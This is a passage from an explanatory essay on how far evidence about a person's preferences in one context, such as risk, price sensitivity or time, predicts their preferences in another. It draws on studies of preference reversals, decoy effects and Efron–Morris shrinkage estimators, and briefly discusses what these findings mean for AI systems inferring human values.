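- 22 asked people how willing they were to take risks, or about related traits such as sensation seeking.
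- 9 came from tasks, mostly with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.
- 8 asked about actual risky activities, such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

The average correlation was 0.20 between two measures of stated willingness and 0.18 between two measures of activity, but only 0.08 between two tasks. Stated willingness correlated at 0.06 with the tasks and 0.13 with the activities. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If people were perfectly consistent, those averages would range from 1 to 1,507. For the tasks, the averages were almost as tightly bunched as they would be if each task's ranking were random.

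The researchers nevertheless found a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor that psychologists use to summarise performance on intelligence tests. It came from the stated preferences and extended to real activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* uses the same factors and reports that the general one accounts for 61 percent of the explained variance. Seven more specific factors, for areas such as health, finance and traffic, account for the rest.

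The 61 percent is a share of only the variance that the factors explained. With average correlations of 0.2 or less, most of the variance must be unexplained, so the figure doesn't justify moving an estimate 61 percent of the way to a person's general level. The general factor was also very stable over time, with a correlation of 0.85 between two sessions six months apart for 109 participants. But that doesn't show stability across contexts, since someone could be bold on ski slopes and timid with money for their whole life.

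*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these measures so far, combined data from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running surveys. Across 358 measures, the average correlation between two measures of risk preference was 0.17. As at Alcoa, correlations were higher between closer contexts. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life, such as driving or investment, explained 11 percent of the variation in these correlations, and whether they were of the same type explained another 7.5 percent.

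### Correcting for measurement error

Low correlations between contexts may partly reflect noise, as they do when an analyst estimates households' price sensitivity separately in each product category. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance between the measures, but they increase the variance of each one. This lowers the correlation:

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{q_1 q_2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{q_1 q_2}}$$

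Here $r$ is the observed correlation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true values. The *reliability* of each measure, $q_1$ or $q_2$, is the share of its variance that isn't random error.

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliabilities from people who answered the same questions or did the same tasks more than once. The averages were 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for activities and 0.25 for tasks. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the formula to the average correlations in their study.

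| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two of stated willingness | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two of activities | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Stated willingness and a task | about 0.1 or less | about 0.26 or less |
| Stated willingness and an activity | about 0.1 or less | about 0.17 or less |

The correction matters most for the tasks. The observed correlation between two tasks is about as low as that between two activities, but mostly because each task is so noisy. The true correlation of 0.80 would justify a lot of sharing between tasks. However, the tasks all concern money, so this correlation isn't evidence that attitudes carry over to other areas of life.

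The corrected correlation of 0.80 is also very uncertain, because the reliability of tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34. A reliability of 0.34 gives a corrected correlation of 0.59, and 0.17 gives 1.18, which is impossible. If the tasks in Frey and colleagues' study had a reliability of 0.25, correcting for it would raise their correlation of 0.08 only to 0.32. Reliability also varies widely between activities, from 0.18 in the ethical domain to 0.91 for smoking. An observed correlation of 0.2 could therefore mean a true correlation of 0.22 between two measures as reliable as smoking, or 0.49 if one of them is as unreliable as the ethical measures.

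Measurement error can't explain why what people say about risk correlates so weakly with what they do in tasks. Even after correcting for it, the correlation is no more than about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different approach, finding that differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Asking people whether they are "a risk taker", however carefully, would therefore help an observer very little in predicting their choices between lotteries.

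The formula can also overcorrect, because errors aren't always independent. Alcoa redesigned its menu of health plans between 2003 and 2004, and the correlation between employees' choices in those two years was 0.20. If we took this as the reliability of an insurance choice, the formula would raise the correlation between health and drug cover from 0.45 to an impossible 2.3. The change of menu is probably one reason, since the same preferences can lead to different choices from different menus. Another may be that employees chose health and drug cover on the same form, so those who rushed one choice may have rushed the other. Shared errors like these make preferences look more general than they are. In years without a redesign, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.90, but Einav and colleagues attribute this to inertia, so it isn't a good measure of reliability either.

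The observed and corrected correlations have different uses. The corrected one belongs in a hierarchical model, which accounts for noise separately. Using the observed one there would count the noise twice and share too little information between contexts. But a single noisy score predicts less than the corrected correlation suggests. If that score is $z$ standard deviations above average, the best guess for the person's true position in the other context is $\rho\sqrt{q_1}\,z$ standard deviations above average.

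If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.80 and scores on the first have a reliability of 0.25, someone who scores 1 standard deviation above average on the first should have a true position about 0.4 standard deviations above average on the second. The score explains 16 percent of the variance in true positions on the second task. Repeating the first task nine times, with independent errors each time, would raise the reliability of the average score to 0.75 and the share of variance explained to 48 percent. Repetition would do little to improve predictions between stated willingness and tasks, because at a true correlation of 0.26, even perfect measurement would explain only 7 percent of the variance.

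### Predicting real decisions

Real decisions are a harder test than a second questionnaire. For *Mapping the Ecology of Risk*, Frey and Fischer (2025) surveyed the Swiss public, asking 4,380 times for a risky choice that respondents had faced or thought many others faced. The most common answers were whether to accept a new job, quit a job, invest money or drive a car. They used the answers to build a list of 100 choices, and added 62 that researchers often study. Another 933 people then reported whether they usually took the risk in each case or, if they had never faced the choice, whether they would.

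One standard deviation more of general willingness to take risks multiplied the odds of choosing the risky option by 1.13, with a plausible range of 1.08 to 1.17. If an average person would take a particular risk half the time, someone 1 standard deviation bolder would take it 53 percent of the time, and someone 2 standard deviations bolder 56 percent. The effect is real but of little use for predicting whether a particular person will quit a particular job.

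Whether people had faced a choice before mattered far more. Those who had faced it had 12 times the odds of taking the risk. One likely reason is that people tend to encounter the choices they are inclined to say yes to. Someone who dislikes heights rarely has to decide whether to go climbing. The contexts a person has never entered may therefore differ systematically from those an observer has on record.

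Willingness to take risks in one area can predict behaviour better than general willingness. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they did various risky things in everyday life and compared many combinations of predictors. The best predictors were impulsivity, sensation seeking, willingness to take health risks, willingness to take social risks, and gender. General willingness to take risks did not clearly improve the predictions once the others were in the model.

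When Asp and colleagues divided the behaviour into five groups, including health, social and economic risks, general willingness to take risks wasn't a likely predictor for any of them. Willingness to take health and social risks mostly predicted behaviour of the matching kind. General willingness did predict behaviour when it was the only variable in the model, but its information overlaps with that of more specific measures. An observer who has no evidence about someone's health decisions might start with a general score, but should replace it quickly once there is more specific evidence. The study relies on self-reports for both the predictors and the behaviour, which probably makes the links look stronger than they are.

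Using a bad model to carry a preference from one context to another can be worse than not carrying it over at all. In an experiment with 1,730 people, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019, *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*) measured several aspects of each person's attitude to risk, including how much they disliked losses and how they weighed probabilities. They then used these measurements in 17 standard models of choice under risk to predict 12 insurance choices by the same person. The choices were coherent and had some correlation with the measured attitudes, but all 17 models predicted them poorly, and often less accurately than random guesses.

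This is an example of *negative transfer*, in which adding evidence from another context makes the result worse. It also illustrates the difference between level and rank. The models carry over a level, using a number measured with one set of gambles to calculate exactly how much insurance the person should buy. The correlations, which reflect how people rank relative to one another, show that people's attitudes contain some usable information, but an observer would have to learn from other people's insurance choices how to translate it into a prediction.

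Patience seems to follow a similar pattern. *Measuring time and risk preferences* studies two choice tasks that estimate people's risk attitudes and their discount rates (how much less they value a reward if they have to wait for it). It reports that the estimates were highly reliable and remarkably stable over time. They correlated well with the financial decisions people reported, but hardly at all with decisions involving risk or waiting in other important areas of life. Because the measures were reliable, noise in the tasks probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. An observer could use someone's patience about money to predict their other financial decisions, but should give it very little weight when predicting decisions in other areas.

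### Price sensitivity in the supermarket

Shopping provides many real choices by the same people, with small stakes and in similar settings. *Similarities in Choice Behavior Across Product Categories* found correlations of 0.32 across categories for price sensitivity and 0.58 for sensitivity to store advertisements.

The study also identified some sources of this consistency. Households with higher incomes were less sensitive to price, as were those that bought more per trip. Larger families and households that visited the store often were more sensitive. If a household is sensitive to price in every category because its income is low, an observer who already knows its income gains less from pooling its purchases across categories. And if its income rises, its old purchases in every category become misleading at the same time.

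A correlation can be real and still be of little practical use. Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta (2003), in *Leveraging Information Across Categories*, studied a shop that knows how a customer buys one type of product and wants to predict how they will buy another. The shop also has a reference group of customers with full records for both. Their method uses the reference group to estimate the average price sensitivity in each category and how the two sensitivities vary together. For a customer with a known sensitivity $\beta_1$ in the first category, and leaving out demographics, the prediction for the second is

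$$E(\beta_2 \mid \beta_1) = \mu_2 + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,(\beta_1 - \mu_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages in the two categories and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. The averages take care of differences in level. The customer's own purchases only determine how far above or below average the prediction should be.

For breakfast foods and table syrup, the correlation in price sensitivity was 0.21. A customer 2 standard deviations more sensitive than average to breakfast prices should be about 0.4 standard deviations more sensitive than average to syrup prices. Iyengar and colleagues expected, and found, very little benefit from combining the two categories. In their simulations, adding a second category also rarely improved predictions of which brand people would buy, although it often improved estimates of the customers' preferences. This can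 happen because a purchase also depends on brand tastes and chance, so a slightly better estimate of price sensitivity seldom changes the predicted brand. That estimate could still help a shop decide which customers should get a discount.

Sensitivity to price is easy to compare across categories because every product has a price, but other tastes may have no counterpart. If breakfast foods have three parameters and syrup has four, there are 12 correlations between the two sets, and most pair tastes with no obvious connection, such as a liking for one brand of cereal and one brand of syrup. The observer has better reason to expect a link when an attribute appears in both categories, such as a brand that makes both products or a low-fat label. The observer can then estimate a correlation for the shared attribute and leave the tastes specific to each category unpooled. Even then, someone may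 want low-fat yoghurt for everyday breakfasts and full-fat ice cream as a treat.

### How much does evidence from one context help?

The value of evidence from another context depends on how strongly preferences there correlate with those in the target context, and on how much the observer already knows about the target context. The table below shows how much the expected squared error in estimating a person's preference would fall if the observer learned their exact position in one other context. It assumes that preferences are normally distributed across people and that the observer knows the average in each context. "Some evidence" means that noise makes up half the variance of the estimates from the target context, and "good evidence" means that it makes up a fifth.

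| Preference | True correlation | No evidence in target context | Some evidence | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price sensitivity, breakfast foods and syrup (Iyengar and colleagues) | 0.21 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Stated willingness and tasks (Bagaïni and colleagues, corrected, upper limit) | 0.26 | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Price sensitivity, five categories (*Similarities in Choice Behavior*) | 0.32 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
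| Sensitivity to store advertisements, five categories (*Similarities in Choice Behavior*) | 0.58 | 34% | 20% | 9% |
| Two measures of stated willingness (Bagaïni and colleagues, corrected) | 0.67 | 45% | 29% | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.3 or less, evidence from one other context is worth using only if it takes almost no effort to obtain. With a correlation around 0.6, it helps substantially when the observer has never seen the person in the target context, but direct evidence soon makes most of it redundant. Both assessments are best cases, because a real observer would know the person's position in the other context only approximately.

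Evidence from several contexts can be more useful than evidence from one. If price sensitivity had the same correlation of 0.32 between every pair of the five grocery categories, knowing a household's price sensitivity in four of them would reduce the expected squared error in predicting the fifth by 21 percent, compared with 10 percent from knowing only one. Adding more categories with the same correlation could not raise the reduction above 32 percent.

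## Is there one objective beneath choices that vary with context?

A person's preferences in two contexts may be correlated because a single objective produces both, or because the same income, habits and upbringing shaped two separate objectives. An observer who only wants to predict choices can often ignore the difference. The difference matters when two choices conflict and the observer has to decide which one reflects what the person wants, or when a single action affects both contexts.

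Someone with one objective, in this sense, has a function $U(x)$ that gives each outcome $x$ the same value in every context. The argument that people have no such function runs as follows:

1. Someone with one objective ranks two outcomes the same way, whatever method the observer uses to ask and whatever else is on offer.
2. People rank the same two outcomes differently when the method or the other options change.
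3. The changes are too systematic to be random noise.
4. The changes don't come from differences in beliefs or constraints, or from mistakes.
5. Therefore no single objective over those outcomes explains people's choices.

Experiments provide good evidence that rankings change with context and that noise can't explain all of the change. Most of the dispute is about whether the outcomes are really the same across contexts and whether the changes are mistakes.

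### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of bets with roughly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers come from one objective, the bet a student chose should also get the higher price.

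| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 83 percent of the time, a pattern called *preference reversal*. Those who had chosen the long shot put a higher price on the safer bet only 6 percent of the time.

To test whether noise could explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability $p$ in both tasks, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. The error rate can differ between choosing and pricing. If $a$ and $b$ are the proportions in the top row of the table and $c$ and $d$ those in the bottom row, this model implies

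$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The right-hand side comes to just over 0.29, but $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, so no error rates fit the data. The closest fit is $p = 1/2$, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. However, this only rules out errors that are equally likely in either direction, so a tendency to overprice long shots would still fit.

In another experiment, 14 men played for real money and did each task three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic give one man's answers in full. All three times, he chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 every time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. If he acted on these answers, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 400, leaving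 him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

Reversals also occurred in a Las Vegas casino, where people played with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that players who chose the safer of two favourable bets priced the long shot higher 81 percent of the time. When the bets were unfavourable, players offered to pay too much to get rid of the long shots. A wish to keep and play the long shots could explain the high prices on favourable bets, but it can't explain these offers.

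Other researchers attributed inconsistent preferences to the way experimenters elicit prices or pay participants. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports an experiment in which neither could produce systematic inconsistency. Participants still systematically violated transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

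### Adding an option that almost nobody wants

Changing the available options can also change a ranking. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 students choose between products described by two attributes. One choice was between a $1.80 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and a $2.60 six-pack rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a $1.80 six-pack rated 40, which was plainly worse than the other $1.80 beer but not plainly worse than the $2.60 one.

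Across six kinds of product, students picked a decoy only 2 percent of the time, but adding it raised the share of the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points. If everyone has a fixed objective, adding an option can't raise the share of any existing one.

The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 students made the choices again without the decoys. Leaving aside the few times they had picked a decoy, they changed their minds in 109 of 541 choices. In 69 of these they switched away from the option that resembled the decoy, and in 40 they switched to it. If random changes go equally in both directions, the decoys account for the difference of 29, about 5 percent of choices, and most of the inconsistency was probably noise.

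The effect also depends on how the options are presented. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered people a safe gamble and a risky one. When the chances of winning appeared as numbers, adding a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14 to 28 percent. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, adding the decoy raised it only from 24 to 26 percent. Frederick and colleagues found no effect in 19 further studies that used drinks people tasted, photographs and other realistic descriptions.

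But the attraction effect doesn't require numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people and found the effect with both tables and bar charts, although its strength varied. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) reports that the effect appears when people can see an attribute as an amount, such as the volume of a bottle, and reverses when they can't, as with colour. An observer therefore can't correct for decoys in the same way everywhere.

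### Describing the outcomes more finely

The main reply to the argument is that the outcomes look the same only because the observer has left the context out of their description. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two, so adding an option changes her choice. She may like apples but not want to be rude. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes, one ranking explains both choices.

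In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea but would stay home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that the second menu provides information about the host. Tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different outcome from tea in a house presumably free of it.

Learning from the available options is a less convincing explanation for some experiments. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, found that people were equally split between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was also available, 57 percent chose the $240 camera and 22 percent the $170 one. The result was the same when people had looked at all the cameras before choosing, so having the $470 camera among their options would have given them less new information about the market.

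The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The last apple passes this test because taking it deprives someone else. The $1.80 beer doesn't become a different outcome when a worse beer is also on offer, since the buyer drinks the same beer at the same price. Broome's rule therefore removes the inconsistency about apples but not the one about beer or the preference reversals.

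Without a rule of this kind, the reply is compatible with any choices. Suppose the observer replaces $U(x)$ with $U(x,c)$, which can give an outcome any value in any context. The observer can then set $U(x,c)=1$ for whatever the person chose in each context and $U(x,c)=0$ for everything else. With two options and ten contexts, there are 1,024 possible patterns of choice. A fixed ranking without ties allows only two of them, while $U(x,c)$ allows all 1,024, so it gives no reason to expect one option over the other in an eleventh context.

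Norms can create the same problem. Bossert and Suzumura treat a norm as a list of options that a person may not choose from particular menus, and ask whether one ranking explains the choices among the permitted options. One ranking can explain the apple choices this way. But Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on what norms can forbid, so an observer could explain any behaviour by inventing a norm that forbids everything except what the person chose. The explanation is informative only if there is independent evidence for the norm, such as guests saying that it's rude to take the last apple.

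Partial pooling restricts $U(x,c)$ in a different way:

$$U(x,c) = u(x) + v_c(x), \qquad v_c(x) \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The observer allows the value of an outcome to change with context, but expects large changes to be rare. If $\tau$ is zero, the observer assumes a single objective over $x$. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the model becomes the theory that predicts nothing because it fits any choices. $\tau$ can be estimated from data, whereas Broome's rule depends on a judgement about which differences matter. However, the statistical restriction doesn't separate good reasons for choosing differently from bad ones.

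### Are the inconsistencies mistakes?

Many economists would keep a single utility function and treat preference reversals as errors. On this view, the observer should pool completely when estimating the objective and include a separate bias for each method of asking. Deciding which answers are biased is difficult, however. If the man's choices in the transcript are right, he overprices the long shot by at least 100 points, but if his prices are right, he chooses the wrong bet every time.

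One way to find out is to show people that their choices conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could use the inconsistency to take their points. The other two refused to change anything. That seems to favour the error view, but the interviewer put increasing pressure on anyone who resisted.

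Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used a more neutral procedure. Participants said, for each of four principles of rational choice, including transitivity, whether they would let it determine their choices. They made 20 choices between lotteries and could then revise both those choices and their views of the principles. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and endorsed the principle, and as intentional if the participant kept it and rejected the principle. Among the clear cases, about 70 percent were intentional.

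This figure probably doesn't apply to choices in general, because the researchers picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the principles. In one case, the lottery that is better by the usual standard could pay nothing when the other would have paid €30, so a person who hates regret might sensibly avoid it. In an earlier experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, which Herweg and colleagues modified, many people revised their choices to fit the principles.

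Intentional violations are also compatible with a single objective, because "winning nothing" and "winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30" could be different outcomes with different values. But these violations count against correcting every inconsistency as an error, because people may choose for reasons that the observer's description leaves out.

### Preferences formed at the moment of choice

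Paul Slovic came to believe that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when they need it, using a method that depends on the task. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the more the long shot could lose relative to the safer bet, the more likely students were to choose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82). The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the winnings affected prices (a correlation of 0.55) but not choices ($-0.03$). Apparently students compared the bets feature by feature when choosing, but started from the amount they could win when pricing.

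If this is right, averaging a person's choices and prices may not bring the observer closer to a hidden true value, because there may be none. The observer can still pool them to predict behaviour, but should do so mainly across tasks that people approach in the same way. Consistency within one task is weak evidence of an underlying objective, since the man who priced the safer bet at exactly 400 points three times may have used the same rule of thumb each time.

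*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed to explain how human values form, also makes values depend on circumstances. Its "shards" are learned patterns of thought, strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular situations. Someone who learned to be thrifty while sharing a student house might still count pennies over groceries, but not when entertaining friends. If the theory is right, an observer should pool evidence from contexts that activate the same shards, even if those contexts look quite different. This requires knowing something about the person's history. The theory is a conjecture about learning, and doesn't provide a formula for how much to pool.

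### Shared reasons and shared ends

There may be something common to all contexts even if choices vary a great deal. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List suggest that a person has a stable way of weighing reasons, while the context affects which reasons motivate them. A simple version is

$$u_c(x) = \sum_j m_{cj}\,w_j\,f_j(x)$$

Here $f_j(x)$ describes how much option $x$ has property $j$, such as low cost, and $w_j$ is the weight of that property in every context. The switch $m_{cj}$ is 1 if the property motivates the person in context $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. The observer can pool evidence about the weights across all contexts but has to estimate the switches separately for each context.

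This version of the theory predicts that if time and money both matter in two contexts, a person will trade them off at the same rate in both. On this view, someone who would pay $14 to save an hour of commuting and $38 to save an hour on the way to a family visit must have another reason to pay more in the second case, perhaps the extra time with relatives. If the difference remains when they would spend the saved hour alone, that counts against this version of the theory.

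De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, finds the common element in people's more basic values. In one example, Miriam values a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus its expected effect on other things she cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid \neg o)\big]$$

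The probabilities are Miriam's own beliefs, and $\neg x_i$ means that $x_i$ doesn't happen. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 units to her. If she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent, vaccination is worth 6 units to her. If she believes she is immune, vaccination is worth nothing to her, although she dislikes the flu just as much. An observer should therefore pool evidence about her basic values across contexts but allow her beliefs to differ between them.

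This seems to explain many differences between contexts well, and it allows predictions about situations a person has never faced. It's less helpful if someone values things for their own sake in only one context. It also doesn't explain preference reversals, since the chances of winning and losing are the same whether a person is choosing a bet or pricing it.

### Leaving some evidence out

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard for welfare that doesn't require an underlying objective. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the wording, order or other incidental features of the choice. Suppose someone choosing between two trains would pay up to $15 extra to save an hour under one wording and up to $25 under another. If the faster train costs $10 more, the standard ranks it above the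 slower one, and if it costs $30 more, the standard ranks the slower one higher. At $20 more, it ranks neither above the other, because the person's choice depends on the wording.

Partial pooling might estimate that an hour is worth $20 and recommend the faster train at $19. Bernheim and Rangel's approach makes no recommendation in that case unless the observer has reason to discard one of the wordings, for example because people misunderstood it. Their approach is safer but often gives no advice, and adding more wordings can only reduce the number of options it ranks.

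Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors question whether preferences are the right target for AI systems. They argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. This idea is also useful for interpreting people's choices, because some choices reflect the duties of a role. For example, an accountant who requires a receipt for every coffee at work may not want one from friends.

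In Bossert and Suzumura's model, a choice provides information only about options that the norm permits. A guest who leaves the last apple therefore gives no evidence that she dislikes apples, and an observer who pooled that choice with her grocery shopping would underestimate how many she wants. The model suggests that the observer should first identify the norm, then pool people's choices among the options it permits.

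### The common mean need not be anyone's goal

All of these views are compatible with a hierarchical model. Exchangeability describes the observer's beliefs, so the model's common distribution doesn't imply that the person has one underlying objective that their preferences in every context approximate.

Suppose someone prefers formal to casual wording by 2 units of choice noise when writing to clients, and casual to formal wording by 2 units when writing to friends. The mean is zero, which represents indifference, but this person has a preference in both contexts. Zero with a wide margin of error is a reasonable starting point for a new context. But an assistant that took zero as a description of what the person wants would write semi-formal messages that suit neither clients nor friends.

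### Actions that affect several contexts at once

Separate objectives are enough when each decision affects one context. They leave a gap when, for example, someone considers a promotion that would take up several evenings a week. Suppose their choices at work imply that the promotion is better than their present job by 3 units of choice noise at work. Their choices at home imply that losing the evenings is worse by 2 units of choice noise at home. Subtracting 2 from 3 would be a mistake, because the units differ. If one home unit is worth $k$ work units, the total is

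$$V = 3 - 2k$$

The promotion is better if $k$ is below 1.5 and worse if it is above. Choices within each context don't determine $k$, however many the observer has. Economists face the same problem when they compare one person's gain with another's loss. Partial pooling doesn't solve this problem and may hide it, because a common prior assumes that both contexts share one scale. Complete pooling supplies an exchange rate only by assuming that one objective applies to both contexts.

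Values from two contexts can be compared if something is worth the same in both. If a dollar is worth the same to someone when commuting as when visiting family, and they value an hour at $14 when commuting and $38 when visiting family, then one hour on a family visit is worth about 2.7 hours of commuting. But people may keep separate budgets, or refuse to put a price on time with their family.

Asking the person to make the trade-off directly probably gives the observer the best evidence, but the answer may depend on the options the person has just seen. In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, where each extra coupon meant $10 less cash. Of those who had just seen gifts where a coupon meant $5 less cash, 73 percent took the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent of those who had seen gifts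 where it meant $15 less.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed building a single utility function from *partial preferences*, the simple comparisons people make within a limited mental picture of a situation. Where these conflict, the procedure would use people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about status. Critics have replied that recovering those mental pictures is a large part of the problem, and that what people say about how to weigh their own values may be especially unreliable. One suggested alternative is to find cases where plausible ways of combining the preferences disagree, and ask people about them. The objection is that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases, as they do about bets.

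Asking about the cases that matter still seems better than letting the answer depend on a model's units. For the promotion, the observer only needs to know whether $k$ is above or below 1.5. The person could say whether they would accept the promotion if it meant losing those evenings, and separately how much extra pay would make up for the loss. If the two answers conflict, the observer should tell the person and leave the decision to them.

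## How can pooling spare a context that really is different?

Someone might pay about $14 to save an hour in nearly every context, but far more when they would spend that hour with family. Partial pooling lowers the average error across contexts, but it may pull the estimate for family visits so close to the others that the difference disappears. Letting evidence from other contexts override a value specific to one is called *over-sharing*. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and their standard example comes from baseball.

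### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris used the batting averages (hits divided by attempts) of 18 players after their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. On a scale where the noise in each early average has a variance of 1, the early averages had a total squared error of 17.56 as predictions. Moving each 79 percent of the way towards the group's average reduced the total to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

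Roberto Clemente had the best early batting average, 0.400. The shrunken prediction for him was 0.290, but he later hit 0.346. Efron and Morris had included him because they knew from previous seasons that he was exceptionally good and wanted to test the method on an extreme case. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) uses the term "Clemente problem" for the way a low total error can hide poor results for genuinely unusual cases.

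Clemente's numbers illustrate this only weakly. His early average was too high by 0.054 and the shrunken prediction was too low by 0.056, so shrinkage made his prediction hardly any worse. But the example does show that the method applied the same proportional shrinkage to every player, whether or not he was exceptional.

Extreme early results were also often misleading. Thurman Munson started at 0.178 and hit 0.316 afterwards. Shrinkage raised his prediction to 0.244, which roughly halved the error. A rule that exempted the most extreme players would have spared Clemente from shrinkage, but it would also have made Munson's prediction, already the worst in the group, much worse.

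### Why ordinary pooling makes no exceptions

Suppose an observer knows that the value of an hour in a person's other contexts centres on $14, with a spread $\tau$ of $5. The estimate for family visits is $38, with a standard error of $10. Ordinary pooling gives the family-visit data a weight of $25/(25+100)$, or 0.2, so it moves the estimate 80 percent of the way to $14, to $18.80.

If the estimate were $94, pooling would still move it 80 percent of the way to the pooled mean, lowering it to $30. That $64 correction is more than six standard errors, and an error that large almost never happens by chance.

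The reason is the shape of the normal distribution. The most probable value $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$y-\hat\theta = \sigma^2 g(\hat\theta)$$

where $g(\theta)$ is how steeply the logarithm of the prior density falls as $\theta$ moves away from the centre. For a normal prior, $g(\theta)=(\theta-\mu)/\tau^2$, which grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. The further away an estimate is, the harder the prior pulls it back.

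A larger $\tau$ would weaken the pull on family visits, but also on every ordinary context. Pericchi and Pérez (2026) make this point about the baseball players in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. To treat exceptional contexts differently, the observer has to change either the shape of the prior or the rule that turns the prior into an estimate.

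### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed *limited translation estimators*, which follow ordinary pooling but never move an estimate by more than a fixed amount $M$:

$$\hat\theta = \begin{cases}\mu+w(y-\mu) & \text{if } (1-w)\,|y-\mu|\le M\\ y-M & \text{if } y \text{ is further above } \mu\\ y+M & \text{if } y \text{ is further below } \mu\end{cases}$$

With a limit of $10, the estimate for family visits would be $28. The limit keeps the estimate's expected squared error from exceeding $\sigma^2+M^2$ however unusual the context is, whereas ordinary pooling has no upper bound on this error. Here, the bound is twice the error of using the context's own data alone.

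For the baseball players, Efron and Morris tried a limit of 0.68 standard errors. They chose it to keep 80 percent of the average benefit of shrinkage while reducing the largest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the error of his own average. The limit changed the predictions for seven players.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunk | Shrunk, with limit | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
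| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.308 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.222 |
| Campaneris | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.200 |

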